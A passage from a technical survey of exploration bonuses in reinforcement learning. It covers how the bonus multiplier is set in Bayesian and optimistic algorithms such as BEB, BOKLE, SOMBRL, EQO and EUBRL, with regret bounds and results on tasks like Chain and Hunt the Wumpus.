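| States | Actions | δ | Discount | β_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 24,000 |
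| 5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 31,000 |

In GP-UCB, the same hundredfold cut in δ raised β only from 6.3 to 7.0, because δ appeared inside a logarithm. Chebyshev's inequality has no such logarithm, so at ρ = 0.00025 it requires 63 standard deviations, while the bound for a normal variable requires 4.1. Even with 4.1 in place of 63, β_P would be nearly 400, because the factor of 95 would remain. That factor comes from assuming that every transition probability is wrong in the harmful direction and that every next state might be worth the maximum, and it doesn't depend on the shape of the posterior.

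### The Dirichlet case

The usual prior for a list of transition probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, which acts like a set of imaginary past transitions. If the agent has an independent Dirichlet prior for each state–action pair, the spread has a simple form:

√(Σ σ_P²) = √(Σ P_b(1 − P_b) / (n + 1)) ≤ 1/√(n + 1)

where n counts the visits to the pair, including the imaginary ones. The bonus is then close to β/√n, the bonus in an earlier algorithm by Strehl and Littman called MBIE-EB, which has no Bayesian motivation. Sorg and colleagues say that they have in effect derived it again by Bayesian means. Their version is slightly smaller, because P_b(1 − P_b) is small when the outcomes are nearly certain.

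With β_P = 6,000, the formula gives a bonus of about 3,400/√(n + 1) for an action with two outcomes of probability 0.8 and 0.2. After 100 visits, the agent would still receive a bonus of about 340 per step, although the real reward is at most 1. The bonus would fall below 1 only after more than 11 million visits.

Optimism leads to a bound on sample complexity. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, on all but a limited number of steps, the agent follows a policy whose value from the current state is within 4ε of optimal. That number of steps is proportional to the sum of C(s, a) over all state-action pairs, where C(s, a) is the number of times the agent must try a pair before its bonus drops below ε(1 − γ)²/4. In the example, with ε = 1 and a maximum value of 20, the Dirichlet prior makes C about 90 trillion. If the agent knows that every action has a fixed outcome, C is 1, so prior knowledge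 improves the guarantee as well as the bonus.

The theorem applies to linked priors only if experience with one pair never increases the number of trials another pair needs. Sorg and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for many such priors, but note that the variance of an untried pair can sometimes increase as the agent learns.

### Chain and Hunt the Wumpus

Sorg and colleagues tested the bonus on two small tasks, tuning the multiplier for each method instead of using the theoretical value. The agents also replanned after every step.

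Chain has five states in a row. One action moves the agent forward and gives no reward until the last state, where it gives a large one. The other returns the agent to the start and gives a small reward immediately. With probability 0.2 the agent slips and gets the outcome of the other action. Always moving forward is best and yields a total reward of 3,677 over 1,000 steps. That total corresponds to rewards of 10 and 2, ten times the values of 1 and 0.2 in the task description. Under the tied prior, the agent knows everything except a single slip probability. Under the semi-tied prior, each action has its own unknown slip probability. Under the full prior, the agent has an independent Dirichlet distribution for every state-action pair.

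In Hunt the Wumpus, the agent explores a cave with a four-by-four grid of locations. A monster, the wumpus, sits in one of them, and each location has a 20% chance of containing a pit. Walking into either ends the episode. The agent smells the wumpus from adjacent locations and feels a breeze next to a pit, but cannot tell the direction of either. It has one arrow, which flies the length of the cave. Hitting the wumpus gives a reward of 1, missing it gives 0 and ends the episode, and every other step gives −0.01. Each episode has a new cave, so the agent cannot learn from dying. All methods received the true prior and updated it correctly.

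| Method | Chain, tied | Chain, semi-tied | Chain, full | Wumpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean MDP, no bonus | 3,642 | 3,257 | 3,078 | 0.266 |
| β/n bonus | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,430 | 0.293 |
| β/√n bonus | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,462 | 0.291 |
| Posterior-variance bonus | 3,645 | 3,637 | 3,465 | 0.508 |
| BOSS | 3,657 | 3,651 | 3,003 | 0.183 |

On Chain, the scores of the three bonuses are indistinguishable given standard errors of 20 to 50, as the Dirichlet formula predicts for the full prior. Under that prior, using any of the bonuses adds about 350 to 390 to the score. Under the tied prior, the agent does almost perfectly even without a bonus, because every action gives it information about the one unknown number.

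On Hunt the Wumpus, the agent earned 0.508 per episode with the variance bonus at β_P = 0.24, compared with 0.291 with the β/√n bonus and 0.266 with no bonus. Sorg and colleagues give no standard errors for this task. If most episodes end with a reward near 0 or 1, the standard error over 500 episodes is about 0.02, and the variance bonus's advantage is far too large to be chance.

The difference comes from which actions each bonus rewards. A count-based bonus rewards the agent for turning around in a location where it has not turned before, although the outcome of turning is already certain and its posterior variance is zero. The posterior variance is positive for a step into a location that may hold a pit, and it changes when a breeze two locations away makes the pit more or less likely. BOSS does worst. It draws several models from the posterior and lets the planner pick the most favourable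 one in each state, so it plans as if it could choose where the wumpus is and fires the arrow on the first step.

Sorg and colleagues also varied the multiplier from 0 to 1. The variance bonus performed well over much of this range. The β/√n bonus performed extremely badly at large values, because the agent spent most of its time on safe, uninformative actions such as turning in circles. Its best multiplier was 0.012, just above the penalty for a step, so the tuned agent behaved almost like one with no bonus. This suggests that a bonus that measures the right uncertainty is less sensitive to β, at least on this task. The variance bonus was still imperfect, since the agent sometimes kept locating pits after it knew where the wumpus was.

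The tuned β_P is far below the theoretical value. The cave has 66 states (16 locations times 4 orientations, plus 2 terminal states), and the agent has 4 actions. With δ = 0.05 and a discount of 0.95 as before, the formula gives about 2 million. An agent with that multiplier would step into squares that probably contain pits to find out whether they do. The sample-complexity theorem permits this, and so guarantees little when mistakes can be permanent, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, and no policy does better once the agent is dead.

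### Putting the interval around the value

Much of the factor of 95 disappears if the proof bounds the error in long-run value directly instead of bounding each transition probability. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for episodes of H steps, with an algorithm called UCBVI. It plans with the observed transition frequencies and adds a bonus whose main term is

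√(8L · Var(V(s′)) / N)

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the pair, L = ln(5SAT/δ), and T is the total number of steps. The form comes from Bernstein's inequality, which gives a tighter bound on an average when the quantity being averaged varies little. With 5 states, 2 actions, 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the factor √(8L) is about 10.5.

Var(V(s′)) is the variance of the next state's estimated value when the next state follows the observed frequencies. It describes randomness in the world, so it is not the variance of a posterior. If an action leads with equal probability to states worth 4 and 6, this variance is 1 however often the agent tries the action, and the bonus shrinks only because of the division by N.

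The two variances are nevertheless related. Under a Dirichlet prior and with fixed next-state values, the posterior variance of the expected next-state value is exactly Var(V(s′))/(n + 1). For an action that leads with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 to states whose values differ by 1, the posterior standard deviation after discounting is 0.38/√(n + 1). For the same action, Sorg and colleagues' transition bonus is 54/√(n + 1) before they multiply it by 1/√ρ. So a factor of about 140 in their multiplier arises because the bonus does not account for which states the agent might reach and what they are worth.

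Weighting by value also improves how regret depends on the episode length H. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². Chen and colleagues show that, when rewards are known and fixed, the next-state variances along an episode add up to this variance. Their sum is therefore at most H², whereas bounding each of the H terms separately by H² would give H³. As a result, UCBVI's regret grows like √(HSAT) up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound for any algorithm. The result applies once T exceeds about H³S³A, or 2 million steps for 5 states, 2 actions and episodes of 20 steps. Chen and colleagues call this burn-in period potentially prohibitive and present a later algorithm, MVP, designed to avoid it. They also use a simpler bonus than the original, which had an extra term to correct for errors in the estimated values.

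### Optimism over plausible dynamics

A robot's state is a list of positions and velocities, so the agent can't keep a table of visit counts for each state. Instead, it learns a function f that predicts the next state from the current state and action, usually with a Gaussian process or an ensemble of neural networks. The posterior then gives a predicted next state μ(s, a) and a standard deviation σ(s, a) for each component of that state.

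Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, apply optimism to this setting without a bonus. Their algorithm, H-UCRL, treats as plausible any dynamics that stay within βσ of the prediction everywhere, and looks for the policy and the plausible dynamics that together give the highest return. To make the search practical, it lets the planner choose the next state as well as the action:

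s′ = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η

Each component of η is between −1 and 1, and the planner chooses it as an extra, "hallucinated" control. If the model predicts that a car will be at 2.0 metres with σ = 0.1, then at β = 2 the plan may place it anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2 metres. β therefore sets how far the planner may shift each predicted state in the agent's favour, and the reward is unchanged.

The extra controls make planning more computationally demanding. For example, a simulated humanoid with 21 controls and 67 state variables becomes a planning problem with 88 controls. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) uses a version that needs less computation as a comparison method. At each imagined step, it draws several random values of η and keeps the next state with the highest reward. That can work when reward rises steadily towards the goal,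 but when nearly all states give zero reward, the candidates tie and choosing the highest reward doesn't guide exploration.

H-UCRL's regret bound is of order √(N Γ_N^H), where N is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each, and Γ_N the information gain. Even with Γ_N = 10 and H = 20, the factor from Γ_N is ten billion. The bound grows this quickly because the set of plausible dynamics includes functions that jump sharply between neighbouring states, so an error can grow at every step. Wu, Li and colleagues, in *Bayesian Optimistic Optimization* (2022), attribute the inefficiency to H-UCRL treating each state–action pair separately, although the posterior implies that errors in nearby predictions are correlated. As a result, a model that predicts favourable outcomes at every pair can stay inside every interval and still be very improbable as a whole.

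Their remedy is to judge the model as a whole. The agent chooses a policy and a model together to maximise the policy's value in that model plus λ times the model's log posterior probability, so it can be more optimistic only by accepting a less probable model. A larger λ therefore means less exploration, the opposite of a larger β. They prove regret of order √K over K episodes, up to logarithmic factors, for models with finitely many features if λ falls like 1/√K. In their experiments, the method did about as well as posterior sampling on several small tasks but worse on random MDPs with 20 states, where the search over models became difficult.

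### Planning in the mean model with a bonus

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, return to the simpler plan of Sorg and colleagues. The agent plans in the mean model, where s′ is μ(s, a) plus ordinary noise, and maximises the expected sum over an episode of

r(s, a) + λ ‖σ(s, a)‖

where ‖σ‖ is the length of the vector of standard deviations and λ plays the part of β. The planner has no extra controls and no models to search through, so any existing model-based method can use the bonus. At λ = 0 the agent plans greedily with its best estimate. As λ → ∞ it ignores the reward and explores wherever its model is least certain.

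The central lemma says that some λ of order √Γ_N makes this objective optimistic for every policy at once. The proof compares a policy's return in the mean model with its return in the real world. At each step the mean model predicts a next state that differs somewhat from the true one. Noise blurs both, so a difference that is small relative to the noise changes the probabilities of what follows only slightly. The resulting change in expected return is at most the highest total reward of an episode times the size of the difference divided by the noise. Confidence intervals for f limit the difference to a multiple of β‖σ‖, and adding up the steps gives

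|return in the world − return in the mean model| ≤ λ × (expected sum of ‖σ‖ in the plan)

λ = C H (1 + √d) β / w

Here d is the number of state variables, w is the standard deviation of the noise, and C bounds both the reward and the model's uncertainty in one step. This β is the frequentist one for a fixed function of bounded RKHS norm, and it grows like √Γ_N. For episodes of 100 steps with four state variables, C = 1, w = 0.1 and β = 5, the formula gives λ = 15,000. As with Sorg and colleagues' β_P, most of this comes from converting errors in the model into errors in long-run value, and the interval itself contributes only a factor of 5.

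The regret after N episodes is then of order Γ_N^(3/2) √N. One factor of λ comes from the difference between the two returns. Another arises because the agent also adds up its bonus along an imagined path, and the true path may contain less uncertainty than the imagined one. Sukhija and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm by Kakade and others has a bound smaller by a factor of √Γ_N, but that the algorithm has to optimise over a set of models.

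The bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ_N grows more slowly than N^(1/3), which depends on the kernel. The squared exponential kernel meets this condition in any dimension. A Matérn kernel meets it only if the number of state and action variables is below ν. The popular choice ν = 5/2 therefore allows at most two variables, which rules out even a pendulum, since it has three (angle, speed and torque).

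Sukhija and colleagues also cover non-Gaussian noise, where they plan with a smoothed version of the mean model. Their bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes than H-UCRL's because it removes the exponent H from Γ_N, but its constant still grows exponentially with the episode length H. Their λ for this case contains L^(H−1), where L measures how strongly the system can amplify a small difference in one step. With L = 1.1 and H = 100, that factor is about 12,500, so the theoretical λ is still not usable.

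### Sparse rewards and a toy car

In practice, Sukhija and colleagues treat λ as a hyperparameter, which they choose or tune without the theorem. They set it to 10 in their Gaussian process experiments. In most of their neural network experiments, a rule adjusted it automatically during training. They trained the networks in groups of five and used the disagreement among their predictions in place of σ.

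With Gaussian process models, Sukhija and colleagues' agent learned faster than H-UCRL on two standard control tasks, a pendulum and an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Both agents did better than greedy planning. H-UCRL also took two to three times as long to compute. It is optimistic in theory too, and Sukhija and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the difficulty of solving its planning problem. A simple objective that the planner can nearly maximise may therefore work better than a tighter one that it cannot.

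The bonus helped most where rewards were rare. With neural networks, the agent solved versions of the hill-climbing car task and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, while two greedy versions of the same method failed. When Sukhija and colleagues added the bonus to Dreamer, a method that learns from images, it made little difference on most tasks. The exceptions included Venture, an Atari game in which plain Dreamer never scored. Penalizing large movements had a similar effect to making rewards rare. Plain Dreamer ended up hardly moving, while the agent with the bonus did not. On two other tasks, the bonus slowed learning. Sukhija and colleagues suspect λ was too large there, since they used the same starting value and tuning rule for every task.

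Sukhija and colleagues also tested the method on a real radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking position. The base method, by Rothfuss and colleagues, starts from a rough physical model of the car. With its original reward, which rises gradually as the car approaches the target, the method performed about equally well in simulation with and without the bonus. For the real car, Sukhija and colleagues gave the reward only when the car was much closer to the target. The agent with the bonus learned the manoeuvre within 20 episodes. The agent without it succeeded in one of five attempts and learned to stay still in the other four.

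Five attempts are few, but the failure is the one that optimism is meant to prevent, since a car that never moves collects no data that could reveal something better. The result is weaker evidence for the interval view of λ. In the theorem, λ rises with experience because β does, whereas in the car experiment it fell linearly from 0.5 to 0 by the tenth episode, after which the agent maximised only reward. The experiment supports rewarding uncertainty early on, but only the form of the bonus comes from the proof, not its size or schedule.

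### Separate bonuses for reward, dynamics and value

Sorg and colleagues gave rewards and transitions their own multipliers, while SOMBRL assumes that the agent knows the reward function. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, restore the distinction for agents that never observe a reward. Such an agent shows pairs of short clips of its behaviour to a judge, who says which is better, and it learns a reward model from the answers. Its planner looks a few steps ahead and relies on a learned value function for everything beyond. It therefore has three things to be uncertain about, and it maximises

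Σ γᵗ (μ_r + λ_r σ_r + λ_d σ_d) + γᴴ (μ_q + λ_q σ_q)

where r stands for reward, d for dynamics and q for the value at the end of the plan, H steps ahead.

The optimism lemma carries over, but it needs λ_r of order √Γ_r, λ_d of order √Γ_d, and λ_q of the order of the larger of the two, where Γ_r and Γ_d are the information gains for the reward and the dynamics. The planned value is then at least the true value minus a discounted term for errors in the value function. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption by Nabail and colleagues that σ_q is proportional to all the reward and dynamics uncertainty the agent would meet after the plan ends. In the implementation, σ_q is the disagreement among several value networks, which is not guaranteed to be proportional to that uncertainty. They also acknowledge that the disagreement they use for dynamics and value reflects randomness in the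 environment as well as lack of data. An automatic rule tunes the three multipliers during training.

Nabail and colleagues tested the method on ten robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called Meta-World, with a simulated judge. Averaged over tasks and over the course of training, the success rate was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% for the same method without optimism. Two earlier methods that learn without a model reached 60.8% and 61.6%. Only part of the gain belongs to the bonuses, because the full method also uses optimism to choose which clips to show the judge. Removing one component at a time gave these averages:

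| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| Without the reward bonus | 75.5% |
| Without the value bonus | 74.3% |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8% |
| All three bonuses, but ordinary choice of clips | 69.3% |
| No optimism | 62.6% |

With the ordinary choice of clips, the three bonuses together raise success from 62.6% to 69.3%, and choosing clips optimistically raises it by about as much again. The dynamics bonus matters most. Removing either of the others lowers success by less than two points, which is too little to distinguish from chance because the ablations used five runs per task and standard errors on individual tasks reached 20 points or more. On the door-opening task, the agent succeeded 84.5% of the time without the reward bonus and 70.7% with it.

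## β as a stand-in for the value of learning

If the bonus is meant to make up for the learning that a mean-MDP plan leaves out, β only has to be large enough for the bonus to cover the gap between that plan and the Bayes-optimal policy. That gap shrinks faster than the width of a confidence interval, which has to cover the truth about the world, and is often much smaller.

### How far further observations can move the estimate

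Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, bounded the gap for an agent with known rewards and an independent Dirichlet prior for the transitions of each state–action pair. Let α₀ be the number of transitions the agent has counted for a pair, including the imaginary ones from the prior. If a fraction p of them led to some state, one more transition to that state raises its estimated probability by (1 − p)/(1 + α₀) and lowers the others by the same total. The absolute changes therefore add up to at most

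2/(1 + α₀)

Suppose an action has led to one state 8 times and to another twice. If the next transition goes to the rarer state, that state's estimated probability rises from 0.20 to 0.27, and the other's falls from 0.80 to 0.73. The sizes of the two changes add up to 0.145, which is below the bound of 0.18.

A plan that looks H steps ahead can include at most H new observations of the same pair, which shift its probabilities by at most 2H/(1 + α₀) in total. With rewards between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than H over those steps. In one step, then, anticipating what it will learn can raise the value of the agent's plan by at most 2H²/(1 + α₀). Kolter and Ng's algorithm, Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), plans in the mean MDP and adds to each reward

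β/(1 + α₀), with β = 2H²

By induction over the H steps, the resulting value is at least the Bayes-optimal value.

This bonus falls like 1/n, whereas a confidence interval narrows like 1/√n. The normal model from the two-arm example explains the difference. With noise variance 1, one more pull moves an arm's posterior mean by a random amount with standard deviation σ²/√(1 + σ²), which is close to σ² when σ is small. The estimate for the arm with σ = 0.2 may well be off by 0.2, but the next pull will typically move it by only about 0.04. So β/n shrinks like the posterior variance and β/√n like the posterior standard deviation. In BEB, β multiplies a variance-like quantity, so its value is not comparable with that of a multiplier of σ.

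How much the agent can learn also depends on how much time it has left. For the same arm, 25 more pulls move the estimate by about 0.14, and 1,000 move it by nearly 0.2, the value of σ. An agent with many pulls left therefore has reason to explore almost as much as the confidence interval implies. BEB accounts for this by making β increase with the horizon H.

### Close to Bayes-optimal, but not always to optimal

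Kolter and Ng's first theorem bounds the sample complexity of BEB. The agent stops updating its belief about a pair once α₀ exceeds 4H³/ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is then within ε of Bayes-optimal on all but a number of steps of order

(SAH⁶/ε²) log(SA/δ)

The best bounds at the time for algorithms designed to approach the truly optimal policy were of order S²AH⁶/ε³, up to logarithms. Kolter and Ng explain that BEB needs fewer steps because it only has to reach a posterior so concentrated that further updates would add little reward, which doesn't require learning the true dynamics. They caution that the bounds are not directly comparable, since the targets differ. BEB's guarantee compares its policy with the Bayes-optimal policy, and both are valued under the agent's current posterior, so an agent with a badly wrong posterior can meet the guarantee and still do badly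 in the world.

The second theorem covers any algorithm whose bonus is at most β/nᵖ, with β fixed and p greater than ½. For any such algorithm, there is an MDP in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent remains more than some ε₀ below the optimal value for an unbounded number of steps. The proof uses two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability ¾ and one with a known reward slightly below ¾. Chance errors in the estimate of the first arm shrink like 1/√n, so they eventually outweigh a bonus that shrinks faster. An agent that gives up the first arm then collects no data that could correct the mistake. A larger β reduces the possible permanent loss but cannot remove it. For p = 1, the proof gives ε₀ = 3/(64β), which is about 0.019 for β = 2.5 and 0.0007 for β = 72.

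The theorem also applies to Bayes-optimal exploration, which Kolter and Ng consider reasonable because exploration that cannot increase reward within the horizon is wasted. This argument holds if the horizon H is the time the agent actually has. In their experiment, the agent plans 6 steps ahead but acts for 5,000, so it values information over a small part of the time it has to use that information.

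That experiment used the five-state Chain task, on which the theorem's β is 2 · 6² = 72. The best value Kolter and Ng found was 2.5. At that value, BEB earned more reward than MBIE-EB, the algorithm with a β/√n bonus, whose best β was also 2.5. Kolter and Ng stress that the task is tiny and not a rigorous test. Sorg and colleagues later found the two bonuses indistinguishable on Chain over 1,000 steps, so the task gives little reason to prefer either rate. The prior mattered more, since BEB did well with weak priors but worse under a strong uniform one, which adds 25 imaginary transitions to each state-action pair. They distort the model, and at β = 2.5 they also cut the initial bonus from 2.5 to about 0.1.

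### Optimistic transitions in place of a bonus

Two later algorithms keep BEB's target but apply optimism to the transition probabilities. Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet introduced the first, BOLT (Bayesian optimistic local transition), in 2012. It plans as if a number of extra transitions had gone to whichever next state is most valuable. For the action with counts of 8 and 2, six imaginary transitions to the rarer state raise its probability from 0.20 to 0.50. With counts of 80 and 20, they raise it only to 0.245, and with 800 and 200, only to 0.205. The optimism therefore shrinks roughly as 1/n without an explicit bonus.

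Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian optimistic Kullback–Leibler exploration*, proposed BOKLE, which lets the planner choose any transition probabilities close enough to the posterior mean. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The permitted divergence is the largest that up to H further observations of a single, already observed next state could produce. It falls like 1/n². For large n, the result is nearly the same as planning in the mean MDP with the bonus

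√(2C · Var(V))

where C is the permitted divergence and Var(V) is the variance of the next state's value. Since C falls like 1/n², this bonus falls like 1/n, as BEB's does. Unlike BEB's, it is small when all likely next states are worth about the same.

BOLT and BOKLE both have sample complexity of order SAH⁴/ε², which improves on BEB's by a factor of H². BOKLE's hidden constant grows as the rarest transition in the environment becomes rarer. The proof for BOKLE also relaxes optimism by letting the planned value fall short of the Bayes-optimal value by an amount that shrinks like 1/n.

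Lee and colleagues compared the three on small tasks, with 50 runs of 1,000 steps and the best of eight parameter settings for each method. Double-loop has two loops of five steps that share a starting state. Completing one gives a reward of 1 and completing the other gives 2, but a single wrong action in the better loop sends the agent back to the start. In RiverSwim, the agent gets a small reward at the downstream end of a river and a reward of 1 at the upstream end, and each attempt to swim upstream succeeds with probability 0.35.

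| Method | Chain | Double-loop | RiverSwim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOKLE | 3,471 ± 44 | 391.1 ± 0.3 | 236 ± 3 |
| BEB | 3,344 ± 42 | 374.9 ± 0.2 | 212 ± 4 |
| BOLT | 3,232 ± 36 | 370.4 ± 0.1 | 215 ± 4 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. BOKLE's lead is clear on Double-loop and RiverSwim, but on Chain it is about twice the standard error of the difference, which is weak evidence after a search over eight settings. BEB and BOLT are indistinguishable on RiverSwim. BOKLE also centred its regions on the most probable transition model instead of the posterior mean, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the divergence.

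### A 1/n bonus with a worst-case guarantee

Lee and Oh (2025) proved in *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism* that EQO, an algorithm whose bonus is c/n, has near-optimal worst-case regret. Kolter and Ng's second theorem had seemed to rule out guarantees in every MDP for algorithms with 1/n bonuses. EQO has no prior or posterior. It plans with observed averages over episodes of H steps, and c is its only parameter.

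The proof splits the usual confidence interval in two. Let V be the variance of the next state's optimal value and L a logarithmic factor. An interval for the average of n such values has a width of roughly √(VL/n), and for any positive λ

√(VL/n) ≤ λV/(4H) + HL/(λn)

since the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The second term shrinks like 1/n, and the bonus covers it. The first term does not shrink with n, and the bonus leaves it uncovered, so the planned value may be too low. But the variances along an episode add up to at most H², which means that the uncovered terms add up to at most λH/4. After allowing for errors in the estimated transitions, Lee and Oh show that with high probability

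planned value + (3/2)λH ≥ optimal value

for every state and every episode. They call this property quasi-optimism. It replaces the requirement that the estimate never be too low with a limit on how low it can be.

The multiplier is c = 7HL/λ, so a larger c permits less underestimation but costs more exploration. Over K episodes, the regret from underestimation is proportional to HKλ, and the regret from exploration is proportional to HSA/λ up to logarithms. The two balance when λ is of order √(SA/K), which makes c of order

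H √(K/(SA))

With this choice, regret is of order H√(SAK) up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound for any algorithm once K is at least about S³A.

The multiplier therefore grows with the square root of the number of episodes, whereas Kolter and Ng's theorem concerns a fixed β. If K is unknown, Lee and Oh raise c each time the number of episodes doubles. A neglected action then has a constant n and a growing c, so its bonus rises until the agent tries it again. The agent can visit a state-action pair at most H times per episode, so n is at most HK. A bonus proportional to √K/n therefore never shrinks faster than 1/√n, so the impossibility theorem does not apply.

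Lee and Oh also prove a result with constant c. If the agent only needs to be ε-optimal, setting c = 56H²L/ε limits the number of episodes in which it falls short of that. This result is also compatible with the impossibility theorem, because Lee and Oh choose c for a given ε, while Kolter and Ng fix β first and then find an ε₀ proportional to 1/β. In both results, a constant multiplier may leave a permanent loss on the order of one over the multiplier.

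The theorem's c is large. For 5 states, 2 actions, episodes of 20 steps and δ = 0.05, it is about 1,600 for 1,000 episodes, 2,700 for 100,000 and 23,000 for ten million. The regret bound falls below the loss of an agent that earns nothing only after about nine million episodes. The bound's main contribution is its growth rate. In experiments on RiverSwim with 30 and 40 states, EQO had lower regret over 100,000 episodes and took less computing time than five earlier algorithms with guarantees. Lee and Oh attribute the older methods' poor results to bonuses large enough to guarantee full optimism in the worst case.

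The role of c is easiest to see in a bandit. For A arms, T rounds and noise variance s², Lee and Oh (2026), in *Unified Framework of Distributional Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, bound the regret with probability at least 1 − δ by

s²T log(4/δ)/c + (3/2)cA

plus the sum of the arms' shortfalls from the best arm. With c fixed, the first term grows in proportion to T, as the impossibility theorem leads one to expect. With c = s√(T/A), the whole bound grows like √T. Take two arms, s = 1 and δ = 0.05. For 1,000 rounds, c is 22 and the bound is about 260. An agent that kept c at 22 for 100,000 rounds would have a bound of about 20,000, while raising c to 224 lowers it to 2,600.

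At c = √(T/A), the bonus c/n equals 1/√n exactly when an arm has had T/A pulls, its equal share. Before that point c/n is larger, and after it smaller, so the agent samples every arm heavily at first and rechecks less later. The drawback is that when one arm is clearly worse, by a margin Δ, the agent keeps pulling it until c/n falls below Δ. This takes c/Δ pulls and adds about c to the regret, so the loss grows like √T however obvious the difference. A bonus of c₂/√n adds about c₂²/Δ, which can grow as slowly as log T.

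The 2026 algorithm, EQO+, uses whichever bonus is smaller and achieves both rates, in MDPs as well as bandits. In exchange, its high-probability bound worsens much faster as δ decreases. So even within one family of bonuses, the best multiplier depends on whether the aim is low average regret, a low risk of very high regret, or low regret on easy problems.

Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, give further evidence that an agent doesn't need full optimism. Their algorithm is the first for episodic MDPs whose expected regret matches the lower bound without extra logarithmic factors, once there are enough episodes. They let rewards and transitions differ at each step of an episode, where the lower bound is of order √(H³SAK). Their main bonus term shrinks like 1/√n after n visits, with a logarithm that also falls as visits accumulate. The standard bonus keeps a logarithm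 of K at every visit count so that no estimate is too low, which they argue makes the bonus unavoidably too large. Like EQO, their algorithm permits some underestimation and limits its effect on regret.

### EUBRL: mixing reward and uncertainty

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, bring quasi-optimism back to Bayesian agents. They object to adding a bonus to an estimated reward when the estimate itself is unreliable. Early on, the sum contains a number that means very little, and planning carries its error into the values of other states. Their agent takes a weighted average instead. Let u be the posterior standard deviation of the transitions plus that of the reward, and let u_max be its largest value, which the prior normally determines. The agent plans in the mean MDP with the reward

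(1 − u/u_max) · r + (u/u_max) · ηu

where r is the posterior mean reward and η is the scaling factor that plays the part of β. For an unfamiliar pair the reward is almost entirely ηu, and for a familiar one it is almost entirely r. Ma and Lee derive this form from a model with a hidden yes-or-no variable for whether the agent is uncertain, and the weight u/u_max is the probability that it is.

The part that rewards uncertainty, ηu²/u_max, is proportional to u². Ma and Lee measure uncertainty by standard deviations, but the mixture makes the bonus shrink as 1/n, like a variance. This is why Lee and Oh's analysis carries over.

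Mixing also removes some of the estimated reward. The expression above equals

r + (u/u_max)(ηu − r)

so it is higher than r only while ηu exceeds r. In the two-arm example, u_max is 1. Arm A, with mean 0.60 and σ = 0.2, scores 0.48 + 0.04η, and arm B, with mean 0.40 and σ = 0.5, scores 0.20 + 0.25η. The agent prefers B once η exceeds 4/3, whereas an additive bonus needs only β above 2/3. At η = 0 an additive agent would simply be greedy, but this one marks down whatever is uncertain. At any η, the same thing happens to an action with positive reward once u falls below r/η. A small η therefore discourages exploration actively.

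The theoretical value of η allows for this. Ma and Lee first analyse the case u = 1/√n, with

η = u_max Υ + R_max √m

where R_max is the largest reward. Dividing by u_max and by n gives the two parts of the bonus. The first, Υ/n, does the work of Lee and Oh's c/n. The second is large enough to replace the reward that mixing removes until the pair has had m visits, after which the remaining loss is small enough for the proof to absorb.

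For an MDP with discount factor γ, regret after T steps is then of order

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A/(1 − γ)²

up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound once T reaches about S³A/(1 − γ). The number of steps on which the agent is more than ε below optimal is of order SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) for small ε, again up to logarithms. That also matches the lower bound, and Ma and Lee believe theirs is the first algorithm to achieve this in discounted MDPs by acting in the environment, without a simulator that it can query in any state. The results extend to priors under which u shrinks like 1/√n and the bias from the prior stays limited. A Dirichlet prior for transitions combined with a normal prior for mean rewards, with known noise, qualifies.

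Ma and Lee also argue that the mixture lowers regret, because their bound on the loss at each step is smaller when the chosen and optimal actions are uncertain. The guaranteed decrease grows like √T, while the term it reduces grows like T if λ is held constant. With u_max = 1, the decrease is only about 1.5% of that term after 10,000 steps.

### Two ways EUBRL can fail

The first failure concerns the Normal-Gamma prior, which treats both the mean and the variance of a reward as unknown. Its posterior standard deviation for the mean depends on how much the observed rewards vary. If the rewards are identical, the agent infers that there is hardly any noise, and its uncertainty falls faster than 1/√n. With prior parameters μ₀ = 0, α₀ = 2 and λ₀ = β₀ = 1, the standard deviation starts at 1. After ten rewards of exactly zero it is 0.12, compared with 0.30 in the normal model with known noise variance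 1. The bonus depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it shrinks far too quickly, and Ma and Lee prove that quasi-optimism can fail. They suggest making the prior's parameters very small. They still use the Normal-Gamma prior in their experiments because it adapts to different noise levels.

The second failure occurs when the prior is wrong but has little uncertainty. For η = 1, Ma and Lee construct a two-armed bandit with such a prior, which favours the worse arm. With high probability, the agent keeps choosing that arm and stays a fixed amount below optimal for an unbounded number of steps. A larger η would help, but the agent cannot tell from its posterior that it needs one. Treating β as the value of learning has this weakness in general, because the agent calculates what it could learn from the same prior that may be wrong.

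### What the EUBRL experiments show

Ma and Lee averaged total reward over 500 runs of 1,000 steps on Chain and the two-loop task. They compared EUBRL with methods including BEB, the posterior-variance bonus of Sorg and colleagues, RMAX, PSRL, and planning in the mean MDP without a bonus. RMAX assigns every state-action pair the maximum value until the agent has tried it a set number of times, and PSRL is a form of posterior sampling.

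| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean MDP, no bonus | 3,078 ± 49 | 233 ± 3.4 |
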